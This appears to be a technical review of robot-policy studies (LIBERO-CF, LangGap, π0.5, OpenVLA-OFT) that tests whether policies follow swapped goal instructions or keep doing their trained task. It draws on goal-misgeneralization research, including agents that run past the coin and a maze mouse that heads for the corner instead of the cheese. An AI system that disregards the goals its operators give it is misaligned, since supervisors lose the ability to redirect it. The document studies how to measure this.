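The three percentages in each cell below are, in order, how often the policy touched the named object, completed the new task, and completed the original task.

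| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Object | 2.0 / 0.0 / 97.6 | 6.0 / 0.0 / 45.0 | 11.4 / 5.8 / 66.8 |
| CF-Spatial | 6.8 / 1.1 / 80.7 | 70.9 / 34.4 / 19.1 | 39.3 / 24.4 / 56.9 |
| CF-Long | 4.0 / 0.2 / 54.4 | 20.4 / 1.1 / 63.1 | 51.6 / 15.8 / 50.4 |
| CF-OOD | 6.0 / 0.1 / 81.7 | 18.0 / 2.7 / 52.9 | 20.7 / 6.9 / 69.6 |
| Average | 4.7 / 0.4 / 78.6 | 28.8 / 9.6 / 45.0 | 30.8 / 13.2 / 60.9 |

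OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the new instruction, and in 78.6% of runs it carried out the original task. π0.5 did better but still completed the original task more than four times as often as the new one.

Some individual results don't follow the averages. π0.5 did slightly better with objects that were absent from its fine-tuning (6.9%) than with the different objects of CF-Object (5.8%), and better still with background objects. On CF-Spatial, the older π0 touched the named object far more often than π0.5 did. X-VLA, a smaller policy, completed 47.6% of the new tasks in CF-Long and none in CF-Object. The suites differ in layout and difficulty as well as familiarity, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a goal being new.

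A run can also count as both faithful and biased. On CF-Long, π0.5 touched the new target in 51.6% of runs and the original one in 58.4%, so it must have touched both in at least 10%. The benchmark's results don't include how often each policy touches the new target under the *original* instruction, so a grounding rate of 4.7% could be mostly accidental contact.

### What the scene suggests by itself

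To measure how much of the task a policy can infer from the scene, the researchers also removed the instruction on the standard LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of runs on average, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%, compared with over 94% for each policy with instructions. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% on LIBERO-Object, 85.0% on LIBERO-Long and 83.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, but 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal.

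These rates can misrepresent the strength of a policy's default, as π0's results show. Without an instruction, π0 completed the LIBERO-Object tasks in 26.8% of runs. In CF-Object, where the instruction named something else, it completed the original task in 45.0%. The gap is wider for the long tasks, at 15.6% without an instruction and 63.1% with the wrong one. The sets of tasks aren't identical, but the likely explanation is that missing text disrupts π0, while a readable instruction for the wrong task still triggers the usual one.

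Maps of where π0.5 grasped in 50 runs on pick-and-place tasks from CF-Spatial show its response to the instruction in more detail. With the original instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the original object, and with no instruction they still centred mainly there. With the new instruction, they spread over both the original object and the new one. So the new instruction does direct the arm towards the right object in some runs, even when the robot doesn't finish the task.

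The most encouraging results come from a real robot arm. Researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that included picking up a cup, but none with a Rubik's Cube or a basketball. They then put all three objects in view and gave the instruction for each one ten times. The robot picked up the cup in 9 of its ten trials, the cube in 5 and the basketball in 6. A policy that could only replay routines from fine-tuning would have picked up the cube and the basketball far less often.

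When the goal was the cube, the robot failed five times. It picked up the basketball in three of those runs, went for the trained cup in one, and fumbled its grasp of the cube in the other. *When Vision Overrides Language* counts the first four as the robot falling back on a learned habit, but the breakdown suggests something else, because the basketball was just as new to the robot as the cube. When the goal was the basketball, the robot did go for the cup in three of its four failures.

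### LangGap

LIBERO-CF mostly replaces the object that the robot should handle. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) also changes the destination, the description of the object and the action, one at a time and in an unchanged layout. Hou and Zhao kept 59 new tasks after checking in the simulator that the robot could grasp the object, reach the destination and trigger the success predicate. A policy that always carries out the scene's original task scores zero on these. They ran the π0.5 policy 20 times on each task, and it completed 93.8% of the runs on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% of those on the new ones.

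| What changes | Example | New tasks | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | the ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | onto the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0.0% |
| Which of two identical bowls | the one beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

These rows mix easy and hard cases. When Hou and Zhao changed the object in LIBERO-Object scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 37.7% of runs. In LIBERO-Spatial scenes, where the new object was a ramekin or the cookies, it succeeded in 3 of 160 runs. Nine of the eleven successes with the second bowl came from one task. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 runs but never opened the bottom one.

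The most striking figure is the zero for destinations, and Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores where the instruction says to put things. But the same policy scored 97.0% on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks include putting the bowl on the stove and on top of the cabinet. LIBERO-Spatial tasks also move a bowl, so sending it to the stove or the cabinet there is arguably a new pairing of goal and scene rather than an unfamiliar goal. The policy evidently responds to these destinations in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen but fails to reach them in the LIBERO-Spatial one.

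The instruction's wording is new as well as its goal, and a change of wording alone can lower a policy's score by tens of points. Hou and Zhao do not include a control that states the original goal in similarly new words. Their breakdown also lists four LIBERO-Spatial tasks as changing the destination from the stove, which is puzzling because every original task in that suite ends with a bowl on the plate.

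Three other policies did even worse on the new tasks. π0 completed 8.6% of them, SmolVLA 6.4% and π0-FAST 2.7%. Hou and Zhao take the gap between π0-FAST and π0.5 as a sign that architecture affects language understanding. But the versions they tested completed fewer than half of the original tasks, so a lack of skill may explain part of the gap.

Four groups have run π0.5 on what looks like the same kind of swap in LIBERO-Object scenes. It completed the new goal in 5.8% of runs in CF-Object, 11.5% in Jiang and colleagues' test, 28% in Xie and Alanwar's and 37.7% in LangGap. Some of this variation must come from differences between trained versions. The choice of pairs probably also matters, since CF-Object has ten tasks and LangGap 22, while the other two groups used all 50 combinations. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 tends to reach for the requested object's old place, and this habit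 could easily raise or lower the completion rate on a small set of pairs.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

When goals are given as coordinates, we can measure how far a new goal is from the trained ones, which is hard to do when goals are sentences. Coordinates also help separate three ways a goal can be new. It can lie among the trained goals (interpolation), lie outside their range (extrapolation), or combine parts the agent has seen separately (recombination).

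*Looking Backward* (2024) tests something close to interpolation on a grid map. The experimenters withhold some cells as goals during training, then send the agent to each of them 100 times. If a withheld cell is at the edge of the map, the test is closer to extrapolation.

Testing on new goals that lie between trained ones can be too easy to rule out a policy that has only stored a list of trained goals. Suppose that success means pushing a box to within 5 cm of the target, and that the agent has trained on targets spaced 4 cm apart on a square grid. An agent that always pushes the box to the trained target nearest the requested one will get within 3 cm of any new target inside the grid, so it will always pass. To detect this, the experimenter has to withhold targets from a patch so wide that its middle is more than 5 cm from every trained target.

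Yang and colleagues studied extrapolation with an agent that is a point moving on a plane. The recordings and their goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lay all around that circle and another of radius 20. An agent that has learned to move along g − s, the vector from its position s to the goal g, can reach any of them. Plain imitation came close to this when it learned from clean expert recordings, but it failed with noisy recordings because it copied the noise. When trained on the clean recordings, CQL+HER, which combines relabelling with deliberately low value estimates for actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half.

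They then built a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, with 200 random goals per task and five training runs per method. Each row below shows an agent's success in the region where it trained on goals and in a region with no training goals. Their own method, GOAT, is a form of imitation that gives more weight to better actions and to goals about which its value estimates disagree.

| Task | Trained region → new region | Plain imitation | CQL+HER | GOAT |
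|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a point | right → left | 92.0% → 30.4% | 100.0% → 94.5% | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| Push a box that starts on the right | right → left | 78.9% → 25.6% | 83.3% → 46.2% | 95.9% → 69.3% |
| Pick up and place a box | low → high | 72.4% → 3.0% | 100.0% → 44.6% | 99.8% → 71.9% |
| Slide a puck | near → far | 26.6% → 0.0% | 43.5% → 7.4% | 76.9% → 29.0% |

All three methods learned from the same recordings, so the data alone don't determine how an agent handles a new goal. The physical task also matters. Reaching left takes almost the same skill as reaching right, but sending a puck further takes a harder hit than any the agent has practised, and even GOAT usually missed.

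Across the benchmark, GOAT averaged 90.3% on the nine familiar tasks and 67.9% on the 17 others. In four of those 17, the goal lies in the trained region and only the object's starting position is new, so the second average doesn't purely measure performance on new goals.

### Recombining known parts

Since that study, researchers have made recombination a standard test for agents that learn from recordings. Park and colleagues include it in OGBench under the name "stitching". In a maze, for instance, each recording covers a short walk, but in the test the agent must travel from one end to the other. The recordings together cover the whole route, though no single recording does.

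*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) describes how test goals differ from training goals. Let β_j be the behaviour that produced recording j, and β the mixture of all these behaviours. Ordinary imitation draws its training goals from states that β_j reaches after the current state s. The test draws its goals from states that β can reach from s, including states that require switching from one recorded behaviour to another. The goal may have occurred many times in training, but never in the same recording as s, so it counts as a new pairing under the grades used for robot swaps.

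Plain imitation did badly here, averaging 31% on OGBench navigation tasks with coordinates, 29% on those with images and 13% on manipulation tasks. Lawson and colleagues then trained a generative model to imagine states that the agent could reach by joining recordings, and used those states as extra training goals. The averages rose to 79%, 56% and 52% without any new recordings, so much of the original failure can't have been due to movements missing from the data.

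The most ambitious test of recombination came in 2021 from DeepMind, whose researchers trained agents to play games in XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds. As Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, explain, every goal in XLand is a formula built from simple predicates φ, such as being near an object, holding it, seeing another player, or an object being on a certain floor. A goal might be

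g = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ∧ φ₄),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The agent receives the formula with its first-person view, and it earns a reward at every step on which at least one of the bracketed options holds in full. Hide and seek takes only two short formulas. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is that the opponent doesn't see it.

The agents were not trained on Capture the Flag. In XLand's version, a player's goal is to get both a purple cube and a black cube onto its own base, expressed as two ordinary "on" predicates joined by "and". After training on 700,000 other games, an agent played it competently, finding the opponent's cube and carrying it to its own base. The agents earned some reward in every withheld task that people could solve.

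This is good evidence that a goal input can convey something new, but "some reward" is a low standard, since satisfying the formula on just one of an episode's 900 steps counts. Stooke and colleagues also describe habits that work for many goals, such as experimenting until the agent recognizes that it has reached a rewarding state. The agents never observe the reward, so they presumably need the goal input to recognize such a state. Still, an agent that keeps moving objects around will satisfy some formulas by accident. A goal swap would measure how often this happens by running the same world with two formulas and checking both in each run. The two formulas would need to have no options in common, because an agent told "A or B" and then "B or C" could satisfy both by doing B each time.

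### Two explanations for the same score

Let q be the share of episodes in which a policy pursues the new goal, and c its success rate when it does. Leaving accidents aside,

P(g′ achieved | do(G = g′)) = q · c.

A success rate gives only the product of q, how often the policy pursues the new goal, and c, how often it succeeds when it does. π0.5 averaged 13.2% on LIBERO-CF, which fits both a policy that always pursues the new goal and usually fails (q = 1, c = 0.13) and one that seldom pursues it but never fails when it does (q = 0.13, c = 1). If contact with the named object counts as pursuit, the grounding rate gives q = 0.31 and c = 0.43. But this counts any robot that headed for the right object but never reached it as having ignored the instruction.

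OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 78.6% of runs, as one would expect from a policy that ignores its instruction. This biased score could also come from a policy that uses the instruction, has no suitable movement for it, and falls back on whatever the scene suggests. Two versions of GR00T often did this when Jang and colleagues gave them impossible instructions. A steady preference for one object also reveals little about the goal input, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that maze agents without any goal input choose quite consistently among unfamiliar objects.

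Coordinate goals have the same ambiguity. Plain imitation placed the box at a high target in 3.0% of attempts. In the other 97%, the arm may have carried the box to a low position from its training data, or lifted it towards the target and dropped it. The success rate is the same either way. Hou and Zhao found 0 successes in 260 runs, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1.5% if the runs were independent. But they report no scores for the original goals in those runs, so the bowl may have ended up on the plate or been dropped on the way to the stove.

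## When failure on a new goal means incompetence rather than disregard

A failure such as the bowl never reaching the stove is evidence of disregard only to the extent that an obedient agent would have succeeded. An agent disregards a goal if it wouldn't pursue it even with the skill to achieve it. Incompetence and disregard are equally bad for a supervisor who needs the robot to change course immediately, but they have different remedies. Learning more skills will let an obedient robot achieve more goals, but it may only make a robot that disregards its goal input better at the wrong task.

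### How much a failure proves

Suppose that before the test we think the agent is equally likely to obey its goal input and to disregard it. If it disregards the goal, it is certain to fail. If it obeys, it succeeds with probability c, its competence at this goal from this starting state. Bayes' rule then gives

P(disregard | failure) = 1 / (1 + (1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c).

| Competence c | P(disregard) after one failure | After ten independent failures |
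|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 90% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

With a competence of 0.95, one failure is almost conclusive evidence that the agent disregards its goal. With a competence of 0.2, one failure raises the probability of disregard only from 50% to 56%, because an obedient agent would usually have failed too.

Enough repetitions can make up for low competence, as the last column shows, but only if we know c. Suppose instead that an obedient agent is equally likely to have the skill (c = 0.95) or to lack it completely (c = 0). One failure then raises the probability of disregard to 65.6%, and ten failures raise it to 66.7%. Further failures mostly confirm that the robot fails reliably, which we'd expect whether it lacks the skill or disregards the goal. Hou and Zhao's 260 failed attempts to send a bowl to a new destination have this weakness.

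The formula also assumes that an agent that disregards its goal input can't achieve the new goal by accident. If it would do so with probability d, a failure multiplies the odds of disregard by (1 − d) / (1 − c). When the new goal is the robot's default, d might be 0.8 and c might be 0.9. A failure then only doubles the odds, so the probability of disregard is 67% even for a highly competent agent.

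### Four ways to fail

An agent can fail on a new goal for at least four reasons, and they leave different traces.

- It may not read the goal. Its actions from a saved state, with the same random noise, are then identical whatever the goal input contains.
- It may read the goal without understanding it. The actions change, but not in a direction that serves the new goal, and gibberish changes them about as much as a real instruction does. If unfamiliar wording is the cause, the training sentence for the same goal should restore success.
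- It may understand the goal but fall into a habit that the scene triggers. We would expect attempts on both the old and the new target, and a clear improvement once the old target is out of sight.
- It may pursue the goal and miss. The gripper goes to the right object, then fumbles or drops it.

A linear probe that finds the object's name in the network's activations rules out only a complete failure to read the goal.

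Misunderstanding is easy to overlook because it can look purposeful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to walk through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of runs, excluding those in which the line blocked the way. Its training had not settled whether the colour or the shape mattered. The agent could navigate and it responded to the objects, but it had learned a different goal from the one the experimenters might have had in mind. This agent had no separate goal input, since the goal was an object in the picture, but a goal-conditioned policy could misunderstand its goal in the same way.

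### Why completing the old task doesn't settle it

A robot that can't interpret a new goal, or has no movement for it, may do the original task instead. Smoothly finishing the original task after a swap therefore doesn't show that the robot could have done the new one and ignored the new goal.

Completing the old task is weaker evidence of disregard if obedient robots often fall back on that task when they fail at the new one. Suppose that a disregarding robot completes the old task in 90% of episodes, while an obedient robot has a competence of 0.2 at the new task, so it fails in 80%. If the obedient robot falls back on the old task in 5% of its failures, it completes that task in 4% of all episodes. Seeing a robot complete the old task then raises the probability of disregard from 50% to 96%. If the obedient robot falls back in 90% of its failures, it completes the old task in 72% of episodes,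 and the same observation raises the probability from 50% to 56%.

Experimenters can estimate the fallback rate by giving instructions that no robot could carry out, as Jang and colleagues did. Their GR00T policies fell back on ordinary tasks in most of those episodes but obeyed instructions that were possible, so a policy can have a high fallback rate and still obey well.

### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

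Langosco and colleagues drew a similar distinction for agents with one fixed goal. In one experiment, they trained an agent on video game levels where it got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but seems to optimize a different reward from the intended one. If the agent had died or got stuck, they would have called that a capability failure.

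They also needed to allow for accidents, because even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. They estimated how often by placing a coin that the agent couldn't see. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, so it wasn't ignoring the coin completely.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the path belongs to an "agent" trying to reach some goal. The other is that it belongs to a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. Averaging over the possible goals R and the possible rules d gives

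p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d),

where η is the weight that each goal or rule gets in advance. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its paths. Low reward with a path that looks more like a device's is a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be a goal, and a device chose its move based on the kind of square in front of it. In the table, a smaller −log value means a more probable path, and the last column gives the resulting probability that an agent produced the path.

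| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path mostly wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure cleanly separates the wandering path from the purposeful ones. However, these paths were scripted to differ in just this way, not produced by trained agents. Langosco and colleagues add that useful prior weights are hard to define and that the sums soon become impossible to compute in large environments. The measure would therefore be hard to apply to a robot arm with two cameras.

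A more basic problem for goal swaps is that the definition requires the agent to act purposefully and get a low reward, but not to be capable of achieving the intended goal. A robot that can't parse "the Rubik's Cube" and falls back on fetching the cup would therefore meet the definition.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the model's behaviour in the test setting fits another goal and not the intended one, even though the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires. If it lacks those capabilities, the paper calls the failure a capability generalization failure. A swap experimenter needs to make a similar distinction when a policy fails on a new goal.

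Distinguishing incompetence from disregard requires a definition of capability that goes beyond what the model happens to do. Shah and colleagues propose that a model is capable of a task in a setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a prompt or training on a small amount of data. They call the definition provisional, and it depends heavily on what counts as "quickly".

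An example from Shah and colleagues shows how hard the condition is to check. An agent must visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it learns by following an expert. When the experimenters flip its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replace the expert with a guide that always takes a wrong order, the agent follows the guide and collects one penalty after another, even though it can observe the reward. It can obviously still navigate, but Shah and colleagues would have liked it to notice the penalty and explore until it found the right order. That takes more than the two capabilities they list for the agent, which are traversing the environment and imitating another agent.

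### Scoring the suspected goal

In mazes the competence condition is easier to meet, because reaching one square takes the same skill as reaching another. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse did badly when they put the cheese elsewhere. But in the same kind of maze it scored high on reaching the corner, which was the goal they suspected it of pursuing. It also still did well in mazes with the cheese in the corner. So the mouse could still get through a maze, and presumably it could have reached the cheese.

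This is the same idea as checking the original goal's success predicate after a swap, and it depends on guessing the substitute goal correctly. In the coin game, for instance, the agent might have learned to run to the end wall or to run right. Langosco and colleagues told these apart by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also estimated the highest score to expect, because random walls make the cheese unreachable in some mazes and no agent could score perfectly. They used the score of agents trained only on mazes with the cheese in random places. Someone testing a robot policy could likewise train a separate policy on the new goal in the same scene. If that separate policy succeeds in 90% of episodes, the goal is valid and such a network can learn it, but the policy under test may not have learned it.

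### New goals that need the same movements

The simplest way to keep a robot arm competent at a new goal is to choose one that takes the same movements as the old goal. *When Vision Overrides Language*, the LIBERO-CF paper, does this on a real arm with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape. It fine-tunes π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the Coke but only one each for the Sprite and the Fanta. Other scenes have the same imbalance, with many demonstrations of one task and one each of two others. Each instruction gets ten trials, with the objects in varying positions.

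| Scene | Success at the practised task | Went for the named object, other two tasks | Picked it up | Went for the practised object instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, Sprite, Fanta | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Tape, mustard, Pringles | 10 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Middle, left and right cup | 9 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

In the can scene alone, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials on the two rarely practised tasks. In seven of the eight failures, it went for the can it was told to fetch but failed to pick it up, so those seven don't show disobedience. It also failed with the Coke in two of ten trials, so some fumbling is normal for this robot.

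The mustard and the Pringles need different grips from the tape. The robot succeeded in 5 of 20 trials with them, but it went for the right object in 14. Of the 15 failures, nine were bad grasps and six were attempts on a wrong object. If we looked only at success rate, this robot would seem nearly as disobedient as the one with the three cups.

The cups are identical, and in all 15 trials where the robot wrongly went for the middle cup, it lifted it successfully. A lack of lifting skill therefore can't explain why it so seldom went for the left or right cup. The robot may have been following a habit, or it may not have connected the word "left" with a place on the table. Matching the movements can't distinguish between these two explanations.

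The match is also never perfect. Reaching for a cup on the left requires a different motion from reaching for one in the middle, and Zhang and colleagues found that policies can be very bad at reaching for a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Varying the positions during testing, as in these trials, helps only if the robot succeeds at the practised task in every position.

### Scoring intention apart from execution

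The can trials were informative because somebody recorded what the robot went for as well as what it achieved. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, turned this into a standard measurement on 50 simulated tasks of the form "put the carrot on the plate". They count the robot's intention as correct if the gripper comes within a small distance of the object to be moved at any point in the episode, and they score grasping and completing the task separately. They ran each task in 24 arrangements with three random seeds. These are the results for π0 after fine-tuning on a large set of kitchen demonstrations:

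| Tasks | Correct intention | Grasped the object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Unfamiliar object to move | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Unfamiliar object and unfamiliar destination | 84.7% | 56.9% | 21.5% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Extra objects and an indirect description | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that robot policies still have a good idea of what to do in unfamiliar situations but often can't carry it out. A swap experimenter who saw π0 approach an unfamiliar object in 94% of episodes and finish in 49% would need to check its record on its usual goals before concluding the same. In the top row, which covers the original tasks, π0 also approached nearly every time and finished less than half the time. Making the object unfamiliar didn't reduce its completion rate, so the missing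 skill is mostly one that π0 also lacks with familiar objects.

Even that comparison needs matching objects. Fang and colleagues found that grasping success varied more with the object than with whether the robot had trained on it. A Coke can, absent from the fine-tuning data, was generally easier to grasp than a carrot, which was common there. Changing only where the robot had to put the object could also change the grasping rate, by up to 40% in some cases.

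A robot can also get a high intention score without using its instruction. The basic scenes contained only the object to move and its destination, so a robot that grabbed whatever looked portable would come near the right object almost every time. Scenes with extra objects test this better. When the researchers put an orange next to a carton of orange juice and asked for the juice, all the policies often disturbed the wrong object. In a goal swap, the scene contains both the old and the new target, so the intention score is more informative after the experimenter subtracts accidental approaches.

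A low intention score doesn't always mean the policy failed to identify the object. SpatialVLA, another robot policy, came near the object in every episode of the original tasks, but in only 42.5% of episodes when the destination was unfamiliar, even though the object was still familiar. The unfamiliar word at the end of the instruction apparently disrupted the first half of the task.

### Removing the old target

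*When Vision Overrides Language* reruns the background-object tasks of LIBERO-CF with the same instructions but without the objects from the scene's original task, so the old target cannot attract the robot. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of contacts that led to a completed task.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed, out of those touched |
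|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% | 16% → 45% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% | 49% → 55% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% | 62% → 79% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% | 51% → 62% |

For π0.5, this is strong evidence that incompetence isn't the whole explanation. It completed 54.4% of the new tasks in the emptier scenes, so it could make the movements needed for at least that many. If it was equally competent with the old target present, a π0.5 that followed its goal input would have completed about 54% in those scenes too. It completed only 24.4%, so the difference of 30 percentage points comes from something other than a lack of skill.

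The check is much less informative for OpenVLA-OFT. Its demonstrated competence is 14.4%, so a single failure raises the probability of disregard only from 50% to 54%. Over hundreds of runs, the gap between 1.1% success with the old target and 14.4% without it is still good evidence that the old target interfered. But in the more than 85% of runs that failed even without the old target, the policy may have lacked the skill, or it may have reached for the spot where the old target used to be, as it tends to do when objects move.

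Removing an object keeps the robot from going for it, but also clears the arm's path and leaves fewer things to bump into, which could raise any robot's success rate. It also creates a scene the robot hasn't seen, which could lower its success rate. So the robot's competence in the emptier scene is only an estimate of its competence in the full one.

The improvement also doesn't show that the robots obeyed. A robot that ignores its instruction might pick up whatever is left once its usual target is gone, and sometimes that will be the named object. Testing the emptier scene with a blank instruction, or one that names a third object, would show how often this happens. But a robot that picks up the ramekin is able to do so, whether or not it was following the instruction.

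### Adding one or two demonstrations

Shah and colleagues' definition suggests also checking whether the policy suddenly succeeds after very little practice at the new goal. The LIBERO-CF researchers did something similar on the real arm, fine-tuning π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative.

They also tested each version with "guidance", which strengthens the effect of the instruction without any practice at the new task. It compares the action a that the policy chooses with the instruction to the action a₀ that a second network chooses from the images alone, and then executes

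a₀ + ω(a − a₀), with ω greater than 1.

The arm therefore moves further in the direction the instruction was already pushing it. Each cell gives the number of successes out of ten, first without guidance and then with it.

| Demonstrations of the task | Left cup | Right cup | Cup on the plate | Cup in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 8 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 7 | 2, 6 |
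| 2 | 4, 8 | 2, 5 | 8, 9 | 8, 8 |

The most useful cell for our purposes is the cup on the plate with no demonstrations. Guidance raised success from 3 to 8 out of ten, and since nobody had shown the robot this task during fine-tuning, it must already have been able to do it. Most of the failures without guidance were therefore not for want of skill. (With ten trials each, the difference is suggestive and no more. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives p = 0.07.)

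The zeros in the top row are harder to interpret. The researchers point out that guidance can't create a skill the robot lacks, which may be why it didn't help with the basket. It also can't help if the instruction doesn't already push the arm in a useful direction. That seems the better explanation for the left cup, because a robot that can lift the middle cup almost certainly has the skill to lift an identical one beside it.

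Two demonstrations raised the robot's score on the basket task from 0 to 8. Success after training doesn't show what the robot lacked before, because a demonstration can teach at least three things at once: how to make the movement, what the instruction means, and that the instruction should override the habit. The robot may have learned all three in the basket task. The left cup required no new way of lifting, so the improvement there from 0 to 4 probably came from learning what the instruction meant or that it should override the habit. On Shah and colleagues' definition, we might say that the robot was already capable of the basket task and the demonstrations only revealed the skill, but they may also have taught it the movement.

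Shah and colleagues' definition also requires a comparison with learning the task from scratch. If a network trained from scratch needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same score, two would count as quick, and we could credit the earlier policy with most of the skill. The demonstration experiment has no such baseline. The researchers also fine-tuned the base policy separately for each amount of data, so strictly speaking the rows describe three different policies, not further tuning of a finished one.

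One result from the version with a single demonstration complicates the four explanations. When told to put the cup in the basket, π0.5 moved toward the basket in all ten trials but succeeded in only two. Guidance raised its successes to six without adding any practice, even though the failures had looked like a lack of skill. The old habit may still have been affecting the arm's movement, not enough to change its destination but enough to spoil the placement. If so, a goal input that is too weak can also cause poor execution, and a missed grasp doesn't always mean the policy lacks the skill.

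### From outcome to conclusion

Suppose the experimenter has ruled out an invalid goal, a setup error and unfamiliar wording, and has run the original goal from the same starting states for comparison. Whether the failure shows incompetence or disregard then depends on what the robot did and on independent evidence about its competence.

| What happens after the swap | Competence at the new goal in this scene | Warranted conclusion |
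|---|---|---|
| It achieves the new goal much more often than under the original goal | shown by the result | it obeys, for these goals and scenes |
| It achieves the new goal equally often under both goals | high | no verdict, because the new goal is something it does anyway |
| It goes for the new target more often when told to, but misses | low | it pursues the goal and lacks the skill |
| It goes for the new target more often when told to, but misses | high | it pursues the goal, but something interferes, possibly the old habit |
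| It completes the original goal | high | it disregards or misunderstands the new goal here |
| It completes the original goal | low or unknown | no verdict, because it may be falling back on its default |
| It achieves neither goal | low or unknown | no verdict until the experimenter has recorded where it went |

When the verdict is "disregards or misunderstands", comparing the policy's actions at a single step under different instructions can help narrow down the cause. If the actions are the same under every instruction, even where the goals need different first moves, the policy isn't using its goal input in these scenes. If the actions change, the next test is to remove the old target. An improvement that depends on the instruction suggests habit, and if there is no improvement, misunderstanding is more likely.

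In 42% of π0.5's LIBERO-Object swaps, the robot completed neither goal, so these swaps belong in the last row of the table. The gripper records suggest that in many of them the robot was reaching for the place where the named object used to be. If so, those failures were due to neither disregard for the goal nor ordinary clumsiness.

π0.5 never brought the bowl to a new destination. If it put the bowl on the plate instead, that result belongs one row higher in the table, because success in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen doesn't establish that π0.5 can do the task in this scene. The easiest next experiment would be to remove the plate and repeat the instruction. If π0.5 then puts the bowl on the stove, it had the skill, and its earlier zero success rate becomes good evidence of a habit. If it doesn't, it may lack the skill, and someone will have to find a goal that requires the same movement and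 that the robot is known to achieve.

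## Why policies stop using the goal, and what training on swapped goals changes

The leading explanation for habits that override the goal input is that the training data never required the policy to choose between goals.

### When the scene already predicts the goal

Operators usually collect robot data by setting up a scene, repeating one task in it, and attaching the same instruction to every recording. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the instruction predictable from the image. If pictures of a cabinet nearly always come with "open the cabinet", the instruction adds almost nothing to what the picture reveals about the right action, and training barely rewards the policy for reading it. The mutual information between instruction and action, given the image, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, which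 here is close to zero. *LangForce* calls this information collapse. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same problem as posterior collapse.

To find out how much the scene reveals about the goal, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images alone and compared it with the same kind of model trained with instructions.

| Benchmark | Success with instructions | Success with images only |
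|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated household tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv, after training on real-robot recordings | 55.2% | near 0% |

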